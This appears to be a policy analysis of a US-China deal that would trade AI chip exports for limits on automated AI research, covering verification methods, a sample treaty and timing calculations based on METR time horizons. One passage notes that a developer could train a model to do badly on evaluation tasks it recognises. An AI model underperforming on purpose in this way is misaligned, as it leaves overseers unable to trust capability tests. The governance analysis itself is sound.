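*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new international agency would check whether each country properly regulated its most advanced AI developers. Countries would have to fix any failures before they could import the best chips in large numbers. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run the scheme among themselves, because all the essential chip companies are based in those countries.

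Belfield would build the scheme in four phases. Suppliers would first register every advanced chip under its own number. They would then record who was responsible for each chip, and auditors could make random checks. In the third phase, chips would get built-in security features, such as a way to confirm their location. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the scheme only in the last phase.

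A country would have to adopt rules including risk assessments before large training runs, protection against theft, reports from data centres and independent tests before release. None of these rules limits automated research, so negotiators would have to add a trigger for such limits.

Belfield notes that the scheme would at least give China a path to looser controls, but thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. China would then need those allies to certify its compliance, and its unsuccessful application to join the Missile Technology Control Regime is a discouraging precedent.

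### What inspectors can check now

Both designs require each country to know what the other is doing with its chips. The table shows how much of this they could learn with current methods.

| What they need to know | Best method available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Misses undeclared sites |
| Location of a chip | The chip answers a remote signal | Someone may steal the chip's secret key |
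| Type of workload | Software analyses power and network use | Nobody has tested it properly against cheating |
| Share of compute used for research | Auditors check company records | Large errors, and chips missing from the records |
| Research itself | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident auditors | AI systems may do the work with few human witnesses |

Counting chips is the easiest part of verification. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately. Hidden sites are harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

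Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those tests involved cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tried to fool the software by disguising the work. Scher and Thiergart expect the method to struggle against a government that wants to cheat.

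They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with a slow link to the outside could still answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. The limit would do less to stop automated research, because automated researchers could run within each group and would need fast links between groups only for their larger experiments.

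Inspectors could also watch the people who do the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations among possible methods. Scher and colleagues would add interviews and resident auditors. They estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes tracking them more practical. Automation weakens this approach. If a laboratory replaces half its researchers with AI systems, inspectors have half as many people to interview, and fewer employees know enough to report a violation.

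#### Auditing how companies use their compute

Auditing compute may be the most promising way to verify limits on automated research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job on their chips and publish how much of their compute goes to each purpose, with independent auditors checking the figures. In their example, a company uses 66 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 per cent.

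A six per cent error in counting the 14 million H100-equivalents that five American companies owned at the end of 2025 would be 840,000, almost as much as Huawei's entire output for 2026. For China's 2.8 million, it would be 168,000. Auditors could also miss chips that a company never told them about. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes undisclosed chips as a way around almost any limit on research, and China's smuggled chips would be an obvious source of them.

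This leaves the two sides of a chip deal unequally able to check each other's compliance. Beijing would know if a shipment was ten chips short, but Washington might not notice if a Chinese company moved tens of thousands of chips from serving customers to automated research. Beijing would have the same difficulty with American companies. Washington could reduce the imbalance by exchanging chips for actions it can observe, such as admitting inspectors and handing over models for testing, but these would still be only indirect evidence of restraint.

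### Location checks and the fear of hidden access

A remote location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, the chip replies using a secret key, and the server times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

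Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years, and notes that Nvidia's H100 already has hardware that could support the check. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could answer from another place and make the chip appear to be there.

Such a check could show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company had not moved to Beijing, but not what the chip was doing, so it would help much more with enforcing export controls than with enforcing limits on research.

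In 2025 Beijing accused Nvidia of hiding functions like location checks in the H20 chip. A location check set out in an agreement would at least be disclosed, and Chinese engineers could examine it. But it would also require Chinese companies to use chips that report to a foreign server, and Beijing might reasonably ask what else those chips could do remotely.

It would help if the two countries ran the servers jointly and the check revealed only a chip's general location. Ansari describes proposals to build the security hardware from open-source designs, which would let experts in both countries examine how it is supposed to work. They would still have to confirm that the factory had followed the design.

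Governments would find a remote off switch much harder to accept. Ansari rates it as politically speculative because many would refuse to let another country disable their chips. Scher and colleagues mention the option of mutual killswitches, which would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. Both countries would then have a strong reason not to break the agreement, but in a crisis each would also have a reason to use its switch first.

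Inspectors could avoid most of these problems by counting the delivered chips in person. China would have to let foreigners into some of its data centres, but the chips would not need to send information to anyone.

### Rented computing as payment

Renting out chips through the cloud lets the seller cut off a buyer's access without building an off switch into the chip. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account, which Ansari notes is already common practice. Its billing records also show how many chips the customer used, for how long and how they were connected. These records give the seller some evidence about use, which it would not get after shipping the chips to Shanghai.

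The American rule of November 2026 made rented compute more useful in a negotiation. Before the rule, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad without Washington's permission, so Washington had little to offer. Now, in return for research limits, Washington could grant the licences that the rule requires.

China has good reasons to prefer owning chips to renting compute. It would lose rented compute on the day the deal failed, and the company running the data centre may learn something about its work. China would therefore probably want more compute for the same concession if that compute were rented.

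A third country could make renting less one-sided. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could put important AI infrastructure in countries that would confiscate or destroy it if a member withdrew. A host such as Malaysia or Singapore could instead agree to cut off a customer only after a neutral ruling. This would work poorly if an American company ran the data centre, since the US government could order the company to stop serving the customer. Even with a local operator, the US government could pressure the host by withholding future chip shipments.

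### An illustrative exchange

These pieces can be combined into a sample agreement, though the terms and most of the numbers are invented. The agreement's triggers use a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated this measure for METR in November.

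| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| First trigger | Any model in either country, released or not, reaches a time horizon of 40 hours |
| First duty | Both countries report monthly on how much compute they use for AI research, and admit auditors |
| Second trigger | Any model in either country reaches 160 hours |
| Second duty | Within 30 days, both countries limit each AI company to using 15 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable |
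| Monthly tranche | 30,000 H200s shipped to China, and rental of the same amount of new computing power in a third country |
| Conditions for each tranche | China has kept its list of data centres up to date, admitted inspectors, submitted its best models for testing and carried out any duty in force |
| Inspections | Each country may demand 20 visits a year at 24 hours' notice, and the other cannot refuse |
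| Disputes | A panel of three rules within 14 days; each government picks one member and they agree on the third |
| Snapback | If the panel finds a serious breach by China, shipments and rentals stop and the United States may drop its own limits; if the United States misses two tranches or breaks its limits, China may drop its own |
| Change of government | Congress approves the agreement, Washington issues a year of licences in advance, three months of shipments wait in a third country, and either side must give six months' notice to leave |

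The tranches add up to 720,000 H100-equivalents a year, close to the 750,000 H200s that the United States reportedly cleared for Chinese companies in 2026. They have no end date, so China always has future deliveries to lose. They consist of H200s because those could still be traded if Congress banned sales of newer chips. The conditions for delivery are mostly things that inspectors can count, and the limit on research comes later.

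The triggers cover unreleased models because companies use their best models internally first. Brinton calculates in *If it's not safe for the public* that between February and September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on the company's capability index. By the time a test of public models alone showed that a company had reached the trigger, the company would already have been using a stronger model for some time.

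Scher and colleagues' treaty allows up to twenty short-notice inspections a year. But it lets either Washington or Beijing veto any inspection, including one of its own sites, so the inspections would be least useful when suspicion was highest. The sample agreement removes the veto, a change both militaries would probably oppose.

#### What the limit would do

The 15 per cent limit comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), a companion to the compute auditing proposal. They roughly estimate that such a limit from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration in AI research by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to make advanced AI safe, and would use it to put stronger rules in place.

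In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider two other possible duties: a lag, under which companies could do AI research only with models at least a certain number of months old, and a freeze, which would ban research use of any model above a set capability level. They find the compute limit about as good as these or slightly better, and would ideally combine it with one of them. If China's models were three months behind, a six-month lag would suit it better because the models it gave up would be less advanced, though it would still have to stop using its newest ones.

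A percentage limit would preserve the American lead of five to one. At 15 per cent, the United States could use 2.1 million of its 14 million H100-equivalents for research, and China could use 420,000 of its 2.8 million. Beijing might demand the same absolute limit for both countries, as Japan did with warships in 1936. Washington would then have to cut its research compute by a further 80 per cent to match China, and would probably refuse. Under a percentage limit, the monthly tranches would slowly narrow the gap, which might make the limit easier for Beijing to accept.

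#### If China disputes that the trigger was met

Suppose an American company's internal model scores 165 hours nine months after the agreement takes effect. Both countries would then have to limit their research. If Chinese models are three to eight months behind on this measure, and the current trend holds, the best of them would score between about 35 and 90 hours. Beijing would have to stop well short of the American level, so it would have a strong incentive to dispute the result.

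It would find plenty of arguments. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The American model's true time horizon could then be anywhere from 72 to 380 hours.

Beijing could also argue that the test measures the wrong thing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google reported about real work at their companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR also found that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable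 Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

The agreement can deal with these objections by settling the test before anyone signs. Both governments would approve the tasks, the human completion times and the scoring method, and then accept the resulting score. The naval treaties were similar, in that a ship's tonnage was an imperfect measure of its fighting power but both sides knew the limit. Beijing could then complain only that someone had run the test badly or tampered with the model, and the panel would repeat the test to check. The tasks would have to stay secret from the companies, since a developer could train a model to do badly on tasks it recognised.

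A trigger based on the speed of research would be harder to settle this way. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so the two governments could cite the same study and still disagree about whether the company had passed a twofold threshold. They could also disagree about the cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

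While the panel deliberates, both countries would keep to the limit and the next shipment would wait in the third country. A mistaken alarm would slow research in both countries for two weeks and delay one shipment. Washington would have little reason to raise false alarms, because its own companies would have to slow down too.

If the panel ruled against China and China still refused to comply, shipments and rentals would stop. China would keep the 270,000 H200s it had received by then but lose access to the same amount of rented compute, which is about 10 per cent of the total compute it has today. That loss, together with the loss of future tranches, might persuade China to comply if its government was unsure about the value of automated research, but probably not if it expected a few more months of research to decide its rivalry with the United States.

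#### If the United States stops deliveries

Suppose both countries accept the trigger, and two months later a scandal over chip exports leads Washington to suspend all licences. China has limited its research and received 330,000 H200s. The 90,000 chips waiting in the third country cover the next three shipments, which gives the two governments some time to resolve the problem. The rented compute is more exposed, because an American order could shut it down immediately if an American company ran it.

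The three-month reserve would protect China from a short interruption, such as a dispute in Congress over licences. But a president who had decided to leave the agreement could also forbid the release of the reserve. American export rules apply to American chips in other countries, and a host country that ignored them could lose its own supply. Approval by Congress would make an abrupt reversal harder but not impossible.

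After two missed tranches, China's remedy would be to drop its own limit. This would punish Washington only if it still valued that limit. A new president who thought American companies could win a race might welcome the end of the whole agreement, and the six months' notice period would do little to restrain a government that was willing to break its word.

American inspectors would also have learned where China's large data centres were and roughly what they did, as Daley's argument about inspections would predict. China could not take that information back. Beijing could reduce this risk by asking for larger tranches of chips at the start, when it was revealing the most. Washington would then face more risk, because it would hand over more chips before any limit on research applied.

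Rules within the United States might make both failures less likely. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that it may be good to start with domestic limits on AI development and then try to extend them to other countries. If American companies already had to disclose their research compute, China would have some evidence that they could keep to a limit, and a new president would have to change domestic law as well as foreign policy to end the deal. But limits the United States had already adopted would be worth less as a concession.

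### Whether the tranches would arrive in time

Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend continues, the time in months until models reach a horizon of *H* hours is

*t* = 3.6 × log₂(*H*/27).

A 40-hour trigger would be reached in 2.0 months, in late January 2027, and a 160-hour trigger in 9.2 months, in late August. A deal that released one tranche a year would release at most one before the 160-hour trigger. If it released each tranche at the end of the year, China would have to limit its research before it received anything.

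This calculation assumes that the pace of progress stays constant and that the agreement uses METR's measure. The doubling time is fairly reliable, since it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The starting point is less certain, and the table shows the results if today's true horizon is 2.3 times shorter or longer than METR's estimate.

| Trigger | If today's horizon is 12 hours | If it is 27 hours | If it is 62 hours |
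|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 6 months | 2 months | Already met |
| 160 hours | 14 months | 9 months | 5 months |

Yearly tranches would be too slow in all but one case, and even then the second tranche would arrive only about two months before the limit on research. Companies' unreleased models may already be closer to both triggers.

Negotiations take time too. If the governments needed six months to agree and the trend held, the best public models would reach about 86 hours by then. The 40-hour trigger would apply immediately, and the 160-hour one about three months later. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years. Over that period the trend would raise the horizon to nearly 9,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, though a projection that far ahead deserves little confidence. Negotiators would therefore have to set the triggers at the end of the talks or agree on a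 formula for updating them with the latest results.

If the agreement began today and chips were sent in monthly tranches, China would receive nine tranches before the 160-hour trigger. Washington could not make a separate export decision for each tranche, so it would need to issue the licences in advance. It would also need to have the chips ready. Access to rented compute could start sooner than shipments if a data centre already had spare capacity.

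Inspections would also need to be faster. Scher and colleagues give members 120 days to list their chips and ask for a new list at least every 90 days. The first list could arrive two months after the 40-hour trigger, and models could improve by almost one doubling between lists. A monthly schedule would require inspectors to count the largest data centres before the first tranche, test internal models every month and deal with smaller sites later. It would also create more opportunities for disputes.

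The first agreement would have to rely on human inspectors and company records, because chips that measure their own use would not be ready in time. Ansari cites an estimate that these chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

The governments could avoid part of the timing problem by dropping the second trigger and applying the 15 per cent limit from the start. They would no longer have to argue about when a model had reached 160 hours, and China would begin to limit its research when it received its first chips. But both countries would have to accept the limit immediately, rather than sign in the hope that the trigger was a long way off.
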